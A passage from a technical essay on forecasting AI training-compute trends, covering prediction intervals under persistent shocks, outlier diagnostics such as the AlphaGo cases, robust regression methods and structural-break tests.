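The shocks have standard deviation $K$, and they accumulate. The natural forecast for $h$ years ahead starts from the latest observation, not from a fitted line, and adds $h\hat{\mu}$, where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the $m$ observed yearly changes. Its error has two parts. The $h$ future shocks contribute a variance of $hK^2$. The estimate $\hat{\mu}$ has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $h$ years turns this into $h^2K^2/m$. The total is

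$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

The intermediate values cancel when the yearly changes are summed, so $\hat{\mu}$ equals the last value minus the first, divided by $m$. In the ten-point example at five years, the last observation has a weight of 1.56, the first has −0.56, and the eight between them have zero weight. An error in the latest compute estimate therefore shifts this forecast far more than it shifts the OLS forecast.

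Ten observations give $m = 9$ changes, and the multiplier is again 2.306. Two values of $K$ are reasonable for a fair comparison with the OLS interval. Independent residuals of 0.3 imply yearly changes with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2} = 0.42$, so a forecaster who measured the changes directly would use about 0.42. The other value is 0.34, because a random walk with that $K$ would typically leave a residual spread of 0.3 around an OLS line through ten points.

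| Years past the data | Independent shocks | Persistent shocks, K = 0.34 | Persistent shocks, K = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 7 | factor of 7 | factor of 11 |
| 5 | factor of 11 | factor of 140 | factor of 540 |
| 10 | factor of 21 | factor of 3,600 | factor of 31,000 |

With the same year-to-year scatter, the five-year interval widens from a factor of 11 to a factor of several hundred. A factor of 540 corresponds to average growth anywhere between 1.2x and 15x per year.

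Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many industrial chemicals. From each past date, they estimated the trend using six years of data and compared the forecasts with what followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as $h + h^2/m$, but were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would imply. To match them, they had to add 63% of each year's shock to the next year's change. Averaging prices over each year can by itself produce some of this correlation. In the ten-point example, their approximate correction would widen the five-year interval by another 30% on the logarithmic scale.

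Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies whose improvement was statistically significant over the full record, which excluded 13 of the original 66, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to exclude, so errors in real use would probably be larger. They also found that faster-improving technologies had noisier costs. Extending their straight-line fit to this relationship to a rate of 4.2x per year gives a $K$ of 0.48 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.42 used above. This is only a rough check, since the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by about 2.3x per year, and training compute is not a unit cost.

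A similar formula covers fits against a predictor other than time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied cost against cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. They replaced $h^2/m$ with the square of the predictor's total future change divided by the sum of its squared past yearly changes. If the predictor has grown at a steady rate and continues to, this ratio equals $h^2/m$, and using the predictor instead of calendar time gains no accuracy. If its growth has been uneven, the slope is better determined. The same would hold for a line of log time horizon against log compute. But the formula assumes the predictor's future values are known, so a forecaster who also has to predict compute must add that error separately.

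### Whether the residuals can settle it

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong model. In simulations with 100 observations, they fitted a straight line to random-walk data and found that the true standard error of the slope was about 12 times the OLS estimate. When they applied the random-walk method to data with independent errors, the reported standard error was about ten times too large.

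With ten observations the mistake is smaller but still serious. If the example's data came from a random walk, the slope's true standard error would be about 3.5 times the reported one, and the nominal 95% interval at five years would contain the outcome only about two-thirds of the time. The choice of model affects the central forecast much less than the width of the interval. At five years, the OLS forecast of a random walk has a mean squared error 21% larger than the random-walk forecast. When the OLS model is the correct one, the random-walk forecast's mean squared error is 70% larger than the OLS forecast's.

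A textbook example in *Stochastic and deterministic trends* shows the same pattern for yearly visitor numbers. Both models estimate growth of 0.17 million people per year, but the one with persistent shocks has much wider forecast intervals. A teaching note from Southern Methodist University shows that the interval never widens for a straight trend with known parameters. According to the note, most economists find this too optimistic, because outcomes fall outside such intervals far more than 5% of the time.

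To look for persistence, a forecaster can plot the residuals in date order. If shocks persist, the residuals will stay on one side of the line for long runs instead of switching sign often. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this by dividing the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring residuals by the sum of the squared residuals. For a straight line through ten yearly points, it should be around 2.2 if the errors are independent and around 1.3 if the data are a random walk. But with so few points, the standard 5% test rejects independence only when the statistic is below a threshold somewhere between 0.9 and 1.3, so the test would often miss a random walk.

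The correlation between successive yearly changes is another check on whether the residuals are independent or follow a random walk. If they are independent, a high year is usually followed by a fall back towards the line, and the correlation is −0.5, whereas in a random walk it is zero. With nine changes, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.33, so the two hypotheses are only 1.5 standard errors apart. Separating them by three standard errors would take about 36 years of changes, far longer than the deep-learning era has lasted.

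Technology forecasters have the same difficulty. Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series, often 15 or 20 years long, too short to test formally whether shocks persist. Lafond and colleagues found that the Durbin–Watson statistic was lower than R² in about half of their regressions, a sign that two series may appear related only because both drift. They took this as support for the model in which shocks persist, but described the formal tests as unreliable in short samples.

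A dataset with several models a year allows a partial check of whether the residuals are independent. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, the yearly averages of four models should have a standard deviation of about 0.15. A much larger value would mean that models from the same year share a shock. Detecting whether that shock lasts into later years depends mainly on how many years the data cover, and adding more models per year helps little.

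The source of the scatter may be better evidence of whether shocks persist than any test. An estimation error in one model's compute doesn't carry over to the next model, unless the estimates drift together. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates have errors of about 0.29 orders of magnitude, which is nearly all of the 0.3 scatter in the example. If most of the scatter in a compute trend is estimation error, the random-walk intervals are much too wide. This argument is weaker for quantities that companies report precisely, such as spending, and there persistent shocks seem like the safer assumption.

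### What slope intervals, R² and the fitted curve leave out

Published growth rates often come with an interval, which readers can easily mistake for the uncertainty of a forecast. In the ten-point example, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 3.5x to 5.0x per year. Compounding those two rates for five years from the line's value in year 10 gives a range of 2.4x either way. The prediction interval is 11x either way because it also includes the uncertainty in the line's height and the scatter of the new observation.

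A bootstrapped slope interval, such as those Epoch AI reports, leaves out the same things. To get a prediction interval, a forecaster would have to add a randomly drawn residual to the forecast from each refitted line. Even then, the interval would be too narrow if the errors of neighbouring models are positively correlated, because resampling models one by one treats their errors as independent.

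R² is even less informative about extrapolation. It is 0.98 in the ten-point example. If compute had grown 1.5x per year instead of 4.2x, with the same scatter, R² would be 0.78, but the prediction intervals would still be factors of 7, 11 and 21. A steep trend has a high R² because the line accounts for a large total rise, even when the data are a random walk with strong drift. A high R² also doesn't show that the error assumptions are right. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), Leitão, Miotto and colleagues fitted power laws relating city populations to quantities such as patents and GDP, and found the assumptions behind log-log least squares compatible with only 2 of their 15 datasets. For AIDS cases, the estimated exponent ranged from 0.61 to 1.13 depending on how they modelled the fluctuations.

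Converting the forecast back to FLOP needs some care too. The ends of the interval convert directly, because taking a power of ten preserves the order of the values: if 2.5% of outcomes lie below the lower end in logarithms, 2.5% also lie below it in FLOP. The centre becomes the median, which is below the mean because an outcome ten times above the median adds more than an outcome ten times below it takes away. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ in orders of magnitude,

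$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{(\sigma \ln 10)^2/2}.$$

A scatter of 0.3 makes the mean 1.27 times the median. The ratio rises to 1.7 with the full five-year standard error of 0.44, and to about 41 under the random walk with $K = 0.42$. These figures treat $\sigma$ as known. If the forecaster has to estimate it, the errors follow Student's distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the mean on the original scale is infinite. Farmer and Lafond forecast medians, partly because they can do so without estimating the variance. The mean still matters to anyone adding up many training runs, for instance to project total electricity use, because multiplying the median by the number of runs would give too low a total.

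### The objection to log-log regression

In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) object to using least squares to estimate the exponent of a probability distribution. They studied distributions in which the probability of a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, such as how many cities have a given population. Researchers often estimate $\alpha$ by drawing a histogram, taking logarithms of both axes and fitting a line. Critics of log-linear forecasts sometimes cite the paper as proof that nobody should fit a power law by least squares, but forecasting a trend is a different problem from estimating a distribution.

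Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial values with a true $\alpha$ of 2.5. Least squares on the histogram gave 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins of increasing width. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, gave 2.50. The regression fails partly because the logarithms of histogram counts don't have normal errors. The fitted line also may not describe a valid distribution, because its probabilities may not sum to one.

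Each point in a plot of compute against time, or of loss against compute, is a measured pair of values rather than a histogram count, so the fitted line doesn't have to satisfy a constraint on total probability. As Leitão and colleagues point out, the least-squares line is also the maximum-likelihood estimate if the points are independent and the logarithms have normal errors of constant spread.

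Some of the criticism does apply here. Clauset and colleagues show that curves that aren't power laws can look straight on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude, so a forecaster should compare the line with other shapes before extending it. They also describe a version of the persistence problem. Fitting the cumulative distribution instead of the histogram gave a much better exponent, 2.48, but each cumulative value includes most of its neighbour, and the reported error was typically a gross underestimate.

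The objection fully applies when the forecast is about a distribution. For example, a forecaster might count how many models exceed 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, fit a line to the logarithms of the counts, and extend it to 10^27. The OLS interval would be far too narrow because the counts are cumulative, so the same models appear in several of them.

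## Finding an influential outlier and deciding what to do with it

How much one wrong or unusual observation changes a forecast depends on its date as well as its size. In the ten-point example, a value ten times too high in the last year multiplies the five-year forecast by about 4. The same error multiplies it by only 1.1 in the fifth year and by 0.38 in the first. Looking for the points furthest from the line is therefore a poor way to find the ones that most affect the forecast.

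### Leverage, studentised residuals and Cook's distance

To calculate the standard diagnostics, suppose the residuals for years 1 to 10 are 0, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and 0 orders of magnitude. The residual spread is still 0.3. Years 1, 5 and 10 are exactly on the line, so adding one order of magnitude to any of them puts it at exactly ten times the original line's value.

An observation's leverage is its weight in its own fitted value:

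$$\ell_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_j-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}.$$

This is 0.35 for the first and last years and 0.10 for years 5 and 6. If observation $j$ rises by $\epsilon$, the line at that date rises by $\ell_j\epsilon$, so the residual grows by only $(1-\ell_j)\epsilon$. A studentised residual corrects for this. It divides the residual $r_j$ by its standard error, using the spread $s_{(j)}$ from a fit without observation $j$:

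$$t_j = \frac{r_j}{s_{(j)}\sqrt{1-\ell_j}}.$$

Cook's distance measures how far the fitted values at all ten dates move when the forecaster deletes observation $j$. It sums the squared movements and divides by $2s^2$, where 2 is the number of fitted parameters:

$$D_j = \frac{r_j^2}{2s^2}\,\frac{\ell_j}{(1-\ell_j)^2}.$$

| Observation ten times too high | Leverage | Height above the fitted line | Studentised residual | Cook's distance | Five-year forecast multiplied by |
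|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.35 | 4.5x | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Year 5 | 0.10 | 7.9x | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Year 10 | 0.35 | 4.5x | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The error in year 5 looks the worst on a plot and has the largest studentised residual, but it barely changes the forecast. Cook's distance ranks the errors correctly, but it measures only how the fit changes over the observed years. It therefore gives years 1 and 10 the same value, although their errors push the forecast in opposite directions. A forecaster should calculate the change in the forecast. Deleting observation $j$ lowers the forecast by $h_j r_j/(1-\ell_j)$, where $h_j$ is its forecast weight. For year 10 this gives 0.62 orders of magnitude, or the factor of 4.2.

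None of these errors is clearly detectable. A studentised residual above 2.4 is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster chose the observation in advance, but the threshold rises to about 4.0 if they search all ten observations for the largest residual. With ten points and a typical scatter of a factor of two, an error can quadruple the forecast and still be indistinguishable from ordinary noise.

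*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) calls an observation with an unusual $x$ value a good leverage point if it follows the pattern of the others and a bad one if it doesn't. Bad leverage points pull the line towards themselves, so they often don't show up in the residuals. Fits of loss against compute are particularly prone to this problem. With nine small training runs spaced evenly on a log scale from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and one large run at 4 × 10^21, the large run has a leverage of 0.91. If its loss is 10% too high, it will end up less than 1% above the fitted line.

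Several outliers can also hide one another. Suppose the values for years 9 and 10 in the example are both ten times too high. The five-year forecast rises 13-fold, yet the studentised residuals for those years are only 0.5 and 1.4. The largest residual, at −2.8, belongs to year 8, whose value is correct. Deleting the point with the largest residual would therefore remove an accurate value and make the forecast worse. Hubert and colleagues warn that leave-one-out diagnostics can fail in this way, because when one outlier is deleted, the others still pull the fitted line towards them.

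### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known outliers in compute data are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind built in 2017. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted trends to the frontier models since 2010, with and without these two. It compared a single line, a line with a change of slope, and a line that could also jump. It estimated out-of-sample error for each by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it to nine-tenths of the AI models and predicting the rest.

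| Fit | Growth per year, both included | Growth per year, both excluded | Mean squared error, included | Mean squared error, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.26x | 5.30x | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Change of slope (growth after January 2018) | 3.33x | 4.17x | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Jump and change of slope (growth after mid-2018) | 4.35x | 4.82x | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The decision about what to do with the outlier hardly matters if the forecaster uses the single line, but it changes a five-year forecast of growth by a factor of 3.1 if they use the kinked line.

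The two models are near the middle of the period, so they raise a single line without tilting it much. The two segments of a kinked line meet right beside these models, so the models raise the meeting point, which makes the earlier segment steeper and the later one flatter. The same happens in the ten-point example if a forecaster puts a kink at year 5 and that year's value is ten times too high. Growth of 4.2x per year then appears as 5.7x before the kink and 3.3x after it. The five-year forecast falls to about a fifth of its correct value, whereas the single-line forecast rises by only 10%.

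The lower cross-validated error is weaker evidence for excluding the two AlphaGo models than it seems, because removing the hardest models to predict reduces the average error even if they belong in the data. It is more useful to compare the fits within each dataset. Allowing a kink in the trend cuts the error from 0.74 to 0.63 with the AlphaGo models included, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 without them. Much of the kink's apparent predictive value therefore came from those two models, although Epoch AI's other criterion still strongly favoured a kink without them.

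Epoch AI's 2022 study found a similar sensitivity among models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022. Removing the two AlphaGo models raised R² from 0.66 to 0.93 and lowered the upper end of the slope's interval from 1.6 to 0.6 orders of magnitude per year. The central doubling time in the study's table changed only from 8.5 to 7.5 months. The text describes the slower trend as a one-year doubling, but the table's slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year supports 8.5 months. The removal also increased the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because four later models no longer had to beat the AlphaGo models.

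In 2018, the same models were at the end of the available data. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that compute had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI presented AlphaGo Zero as the most visible example of a new kind of large-scale training and cautioned against being confident that the trend would soon stop. It gave no numerical forecast, but extending the trend over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 predicts about a 560-fold increase. Epoch AI cites Alex Lyzhov's estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would make the extrapolation about 370 times too high.

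Part of that error comes from starting at an unusually high point, and the rest comes from the slope. If the underlying trend was 4.2x per year, the frontier should have grown about 40-fold in those 31 months. Working back from GPT-3, that puts AlphaGo Zero about 27 times above trend, and the steep slope accounts for the remaining factor of 14. The outliers explain only part of the steepness. For the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 3.7 months with all models and still only 4.5 months without any of the large-scale ones.

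### Whether the AlphaGo models belong in the fit

In 2024, Epoch AI excluded the two models because they weren't typical of modern machine learning. They learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. Excluding models because of the kind of system they are is better than excluding them only because they are far from the line. But the same reason also seems to apply to other game-playing systems in Epoch AI's data, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and Epoch AI removed only the two with exceptionally high compute.

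The reason has also become harder to apply to new models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training for Anthropic's language models, in which they learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and the leading companies were focusing on scaling up reinforcement learning. Digital Applied, a secondary source, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on the later training of its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model.

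Much of this compute goes into generating attempts for the model to learn from, just as AlphaGo's went into generating games. Epoch AI assumes chip utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because generating output uses the chips less efficiently. Excluding every model trained mostly on simulated data could now remove the models that forecasters care about most.

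The main argument for keeping the AlphaGo models is that a company was willing to pay far more for them than the trend suggested, and another company could make a similar decision. Epoch AI's 2022 study cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. If the models were outliers only because an estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, they would not be evidence about future spending.

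The later data support leaving the two models out when fitting the slope. If they had marked a lasting rise in the level of compute, GPT-3 should have used far more than 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. I think the case for including them in the error estimate is stronger. A value 27 times the trend is 1.4 orders of magnitude above it, nearly five times the 0.3 scatter in the example, and normally distributed errors would almost never produce such a gap. An interval calculated without such projects will be too narrow at the top. None of this was clear in early 2018, when there were no later models to compare them with.

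### Robust alternatives to least squares

Robust methods reduce the influence of outliers without requiring the forecaster to pick them by hand. Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for larger ones, so a point's influence on the line stops growing once its residual passes a threshold. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language-model loss used it. Least absolute deviations uses the absolute value of every residual instead of its square. The Theil–Sen method takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Least trimmed squares (LTS) fits the line to the subset of a chosen size with the smallest squared error and leaves out the other points.

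Statisticians compare these methods by breakdown point, the smallest share of observations that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives a breakdown point of $1/n$ for both OLS and least absolute deviations, and up to 50% for LTS. The usual version of LTS, which keeps about three-quarters of the points, has a breakdown point of 25%. Theil–Sen fails once half the pairs include a bad point. In a large sample where a share $\varepsilon$ of the points are bad, that happens when $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 0.5$, which gives $\varepsilon$ of about 29%.

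The table shows each method's five-year forecast for the ten-point example, as a multiple of the OLS forecast from the correct data.

| Method | No errors | Year 5 ten times too high | Year 10 ten times too high | Year 10 a hundred times too high | Years 9 and 10 both ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 17 | 13 |
| Huber loss, threshold of 0.4 orders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17 |
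| Theil–Sen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18 |
| LTS, keeping 8 of 10 points | 0.60 | 0.74 | 27 | 0.61 | 25 |
| OLS without the wrong points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Theil–Sen does best with a single error at the end, but its forecast still doubles. Staying below the breakdown point only guarantees that the damage has a limit, and the limit can be high. With two errors at the end, every robust method does worse than OLS, even though only 20% of the points are wrong. Two high values in a row look like faster growth, so the methods treat year 8 as the outlier. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) likewise warns that groups of high-leverage outliers can bias LTS.

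LTS gives the strangest results, because with only ten points it depends too much on chance scatter. When year 10 is ten times too high, LTS discards years 8 and 9, which happen to be low, and keeps the error. If the scatter had the opposite signs, LTS would discard year 10, and the forecast would be too high by a factor of only 1.6. The method works better when the error is large compared with the scatter. When year 10 is a hundred times too high, LTS discards it along with one correct point. Hubert and colleagues describe a standard second step that readmits points close to the LTS line. Here it restores the correct point and brings the forecast factor back to 1.0.

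Huber loss and least absolute deviations give very little protection against points with isolated $x$ values. Andreon and Hurn note that least absolute deviations handles unusual $y$ values well but unusual $x$ values poorly. In the example with nine small training runs and one large one, a least-absolute-deviations line passes exactly through the large run, whatever its loss. The Huber line always passes close enough to the large run that its residual stays below the threshold. Release dates are rarely so isolated, which is why Huber loss limited the effect of year 10 in the table. Huber loss is therefore a reasonable check on a fit against time, but it cannot show whether the largest run in a loss experiment is wrong.

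### Choosing exclusions after seeing the plot

Since the robust methods can't reliably identify the wrong points in a short series, forecasters often choose which points to delete by eye. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI decided by visual inspection which models were unusually low or high, then chose thresholds that selected them. It disclosed this and tested other thresholds for the high group. By default, it removed only low outliers from its fits because it wanted to study the models at the frontier.

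Andreon and Hurn quote a referee who objects to deleting outliers after looking at diagnostic plots. This tends to work with one predictor and a few outliers, but even then "little can be said about the distribution of the final parameter estimators". The usual formulas treat the remaining points as if they were the whole sample. In the example where every observation is correct, years 6 and 7 have the largest residuals. Deleting them lowers the five-year forecast by 40% and narrows its 95% interval from a factor of 11 to a factor of 7. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) recommends removing at least the bad leverage points, but warns that after too many deletions the line may no longer describe the relationship of interest.

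A better procedure is to check the records before removing an outlier, as in a case from Hubert and colleagues. A robust fit to 217 measurements of foam from a Shell laboratory flagged several outliers. The scientists found in the records that some of these samples came from a different production technique, so they removed them. They found no explanation for others, including one with high leverage, so a large measurement error remained possible.

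For compute data, a forecaster could write the exclusion rule before fitting and base it on how developers trained the model or how good the compute estimate is. The rule should apply equally to models close to the trend line. For example, it could exclude estimates based only on benchmark scores, but it shouldn't single out particular models, such as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. If the rule doesn't cover an outlier, publishing the forecast with and without that outlier is better than inventing a new rule. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on the choice, though the two forecasts don't by themselves give a valid prediction interval.

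### When the newest point is off the line

Suppose an observation arrives in year 11 that is ten times the value predicted by the line fitted to the first ten. Its studentised residual equals its forecast error divided by the standard error of the one-year forecast, which is about 2.8. If the assumptions hold, a miss at least this large in either direction has a probability of about 2.5%. This figure needs no correction for searching the data for an outlier, because the forecaster knew in advance which point to test. However, someone who tests every new observation at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about one time in twenty.

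The test can show that the point is unusual, but not whether the change will last. As in the earlier six-year series, refitting OLS gives a compromise. It raises the five-year forecast by a factor of 3.5, when the right change is either none, if the point is a one-off, or a factor of ten, if the level has risen permanently. I would publish the two forecasts separately, with a probability for each. Data from year 12 would help a lot in choosing between them. With independent scatter of 0.3, choosing the forecast nearer to the year 12 value would be wrong about one time in ten. If shocks persist, there is no old level to return to, and the forecast should start from the newest observation once the forecaster has ruled out an estimation error.

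New points can also fall below the trend. In September 2025, Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and predicted that GPT-6 probably wouldn't, which treats GPT-5 as a temporary departure. Anthropic's 2026 models are harder to interpret. backslashN reports that, according to the company, most of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 from 2025. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

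A trend fitted to the running top five or ten models by training compute includes any model with unusually high compute but leaves out a leading model that needed less. If companies began to make most of their progress with smaller training runs, the fitted line could therefore continue unchanged while becoming less relevant to capabilities. Forecasters could check for this by also plotting the compute of the most capable models, chosen by benchmark results, where they can get figures.

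Whether recent capability data show a new regime is disputed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with research was probably the main cause. The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same change happening later.

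Treating the newest points as outliers would miss the acceleration under either explanation, but the two explanations imply different forecasts. If Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning late, its slope would rise once, and the slope of the overall frontier would rise only if Anthropic's new pace exceeded OpenAI's. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope could keep rising. METR had access to internal evidence that might help distinguish the explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

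## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

The prediction intervals in the ten-point example assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate. A lasting change in that rate can, within a few years, cause more forecast error than all the scatter in the data. Statistical tests can detect such a change in hindsight, but with one observation a year they usually detect it too late to be useful for forecasting.

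### Known dates and searched dates

A forecaster who suspected a particular date before looking at the data can use the Chow test. It compares one line through all $n$ observations with two separate lines, one before the date and one after. If $S$ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums around the two separate lines, then

$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/2}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-4)}.$$

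The numerator is the improvement in fit for each of the two extra parameters, and the denominator is the scatter that remains.

Suppose the true growth rate in the ten-point example was constant at 4.2x per year. A line fitted to the first five observations also gives 4.2x, but chance scatter makes the last five give only 3.0x, which would look like a slowdown on a plot. Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared residuals from 0.72 to 0.46, so $F$ is 1.7, below the 5% threshold of 5.1. If the trend had not changed, $F$ would be at least this high about 26% of the time.

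Usually, though, forecasters suspect a date because they saw a bend in the plot. The Quandt–Andrews test allows for this by calculating $F$ at every candidate date and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold. If each side must have at least three observations, the example has five candidate dates, and the largest $F$ is 2.5, for a break after year 7. A simple correction for trying five dates is to require significance at 1% instead of 5%, which raises the threshold from 5.1 to 10.9.

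For long series, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for $F$ multiplied by the number of parameters that may change. With two parameters and a search for the break date over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold is 11.72, compared with 5.99 for a date fixed in advance. A forecaster who searched but still used 5.99 would find a break in roughly a third of series that had none. Searching the middle 90% raises the threshold to 12.80.

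These thresholds don't apply directly to a compute trend. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, points out that they require predictors whose distribution stays the same over time, and a calendar date always increases. He also warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. For his example model of US GDP growth, with about 200 quarterly observations, the standard thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008, but a simulation gave 0.106.

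The safest approach is to simulate many series without a break, run the same search on each, and count how often the largest $F$ is as high as in the real data. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, did this for 40 years of US output. At five dates, $F$ exceeded 3.1, the textbook 5% threshold for a significant break. Correcting for the small sample raised the threshold to 5.5 in the middle of the series, and allowing for a search over all dates raised it to 10.2. The largest $F$ in the data was 6.14, which a series with no break would exceed about 40% of the time.

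Recent changes are the hardest to test. Hansen notes that searches for a change normally skip the last 15% of the data, where the test has little power, although this is the most important period for forecasting. Another test compares the latest residuals with earlier blocks of the same length. With ten yearly observations and two-year blocks, there are only seven earlier blocks, so the latest would be more extreme than all of them by chance about one time in eight.

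### Several breaks, and comparison by BIC

The growth rate may have changed more than once. Bai and Perron's method, reviewed in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), chooses the break dates that minimise the total sum of squared residuals. It first calculates the fit for every possible segment, of which there are at most $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ observations, and then finds the best combination, which avoids running a new regression for every possible set of dates.

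To choose the number of breaks, a forecaster can test one break against none, then two against one, and stop when the improvement is no longer significant. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early. If compute growth surged for three years and then returned to its old rate, a single break might hardly improve the fit, and the forecaster would stop before testing two. They recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a limit such as five. Hansen suggests finding the latest break by repeatedly splitting the data, but Casini and Perron cite a result that estimating breaks one at a time can fail when they are in a linear trend. Estimating all the dates together is therefore better for compute trends.

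The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares fits without a significance threshold. For normal errors and a fit with $k$ parameters, it is

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(S/n) + k\ln n,$$

apart from a constant, and lower is better. Extra breaks reduce $S$ but increase the penalty. In the ten-point example, the best two-line fit has a BIC 0.8 higher than the single line if the break date counts as a parameter, but 1.5 lower if it doesn't. A forecaster who forgot to count the date would therefore choose a break that isn't there. Casini and Perron also report simulations in which sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

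Persistent shocks make all of these methods less reliable, because a random walk can drift away from a straight line for years and look as if its slope has changed. Casini and Perron review tests designed to work whether or not shocks persist, and find that Perron and Yabu's test has the most power overall. These tests would suit compute data well in principle, but their thresholds come from large-sample theory and are unreliable with only ten observations.

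### How forecasters have divided the history of compute

Epoch AI's 2022 study divided the history of training compute into three eras:

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

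The evidence that compute growth accelerated around 2010 is convincing. The ranges for the doubling time before and after that point are far apart, and starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months. Extending the old trend from 2010 to 2022 would have given a forecast about 370,000 times lower than the new trend gives.

The evidence for a separate large-scale era is much weaker. Epoch AI picked the large-scale models by eye and said that their slower growth could be noise. Among models that set a compute record, it found equally fast growth before and after September 2015. Earlier studies show that short periods can be misleading. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 means growth of 11x per year, while Lyzhov's estimate of more than two years for 2018 to 2020 means less than 1.5x.

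In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also used BIC to compare the single line with three alternatives: the kink, the jump with a change of slope, and hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate keeps rising. It repeated each comparison on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. A negative BIC difference in the table favours the alternative over the single line.

| Models | Alternative | BIC difference | Range across resamples | Resamples favouring it | Break date and range |
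|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | Kink | +6.2 | −10.2 to 8.4 | 42% | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Notable | Jump | +9.5 | −13.1 to 9.0 | 46% | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Notable | Hyperbolic | +2.7 | −4.3 to 8.6 | 24% | none |
| Frontier | Kink | −37.9 | −56.3 to −22.9 | 100% | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| Frontier | Jump | −44.2 | −72.1 to −23.9 | 100% | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
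| Frontier | Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 27.0 to 49.9 | 0% | none |
| Frontier without the AlphaGo outliers | Kink | −20.9 | −38.7 to −8.8 | 100% | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| Frontier without the AlphaGo outliers | Jump | −19.2 | −41.5 to −7.4 | 100% | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to June 2020) |

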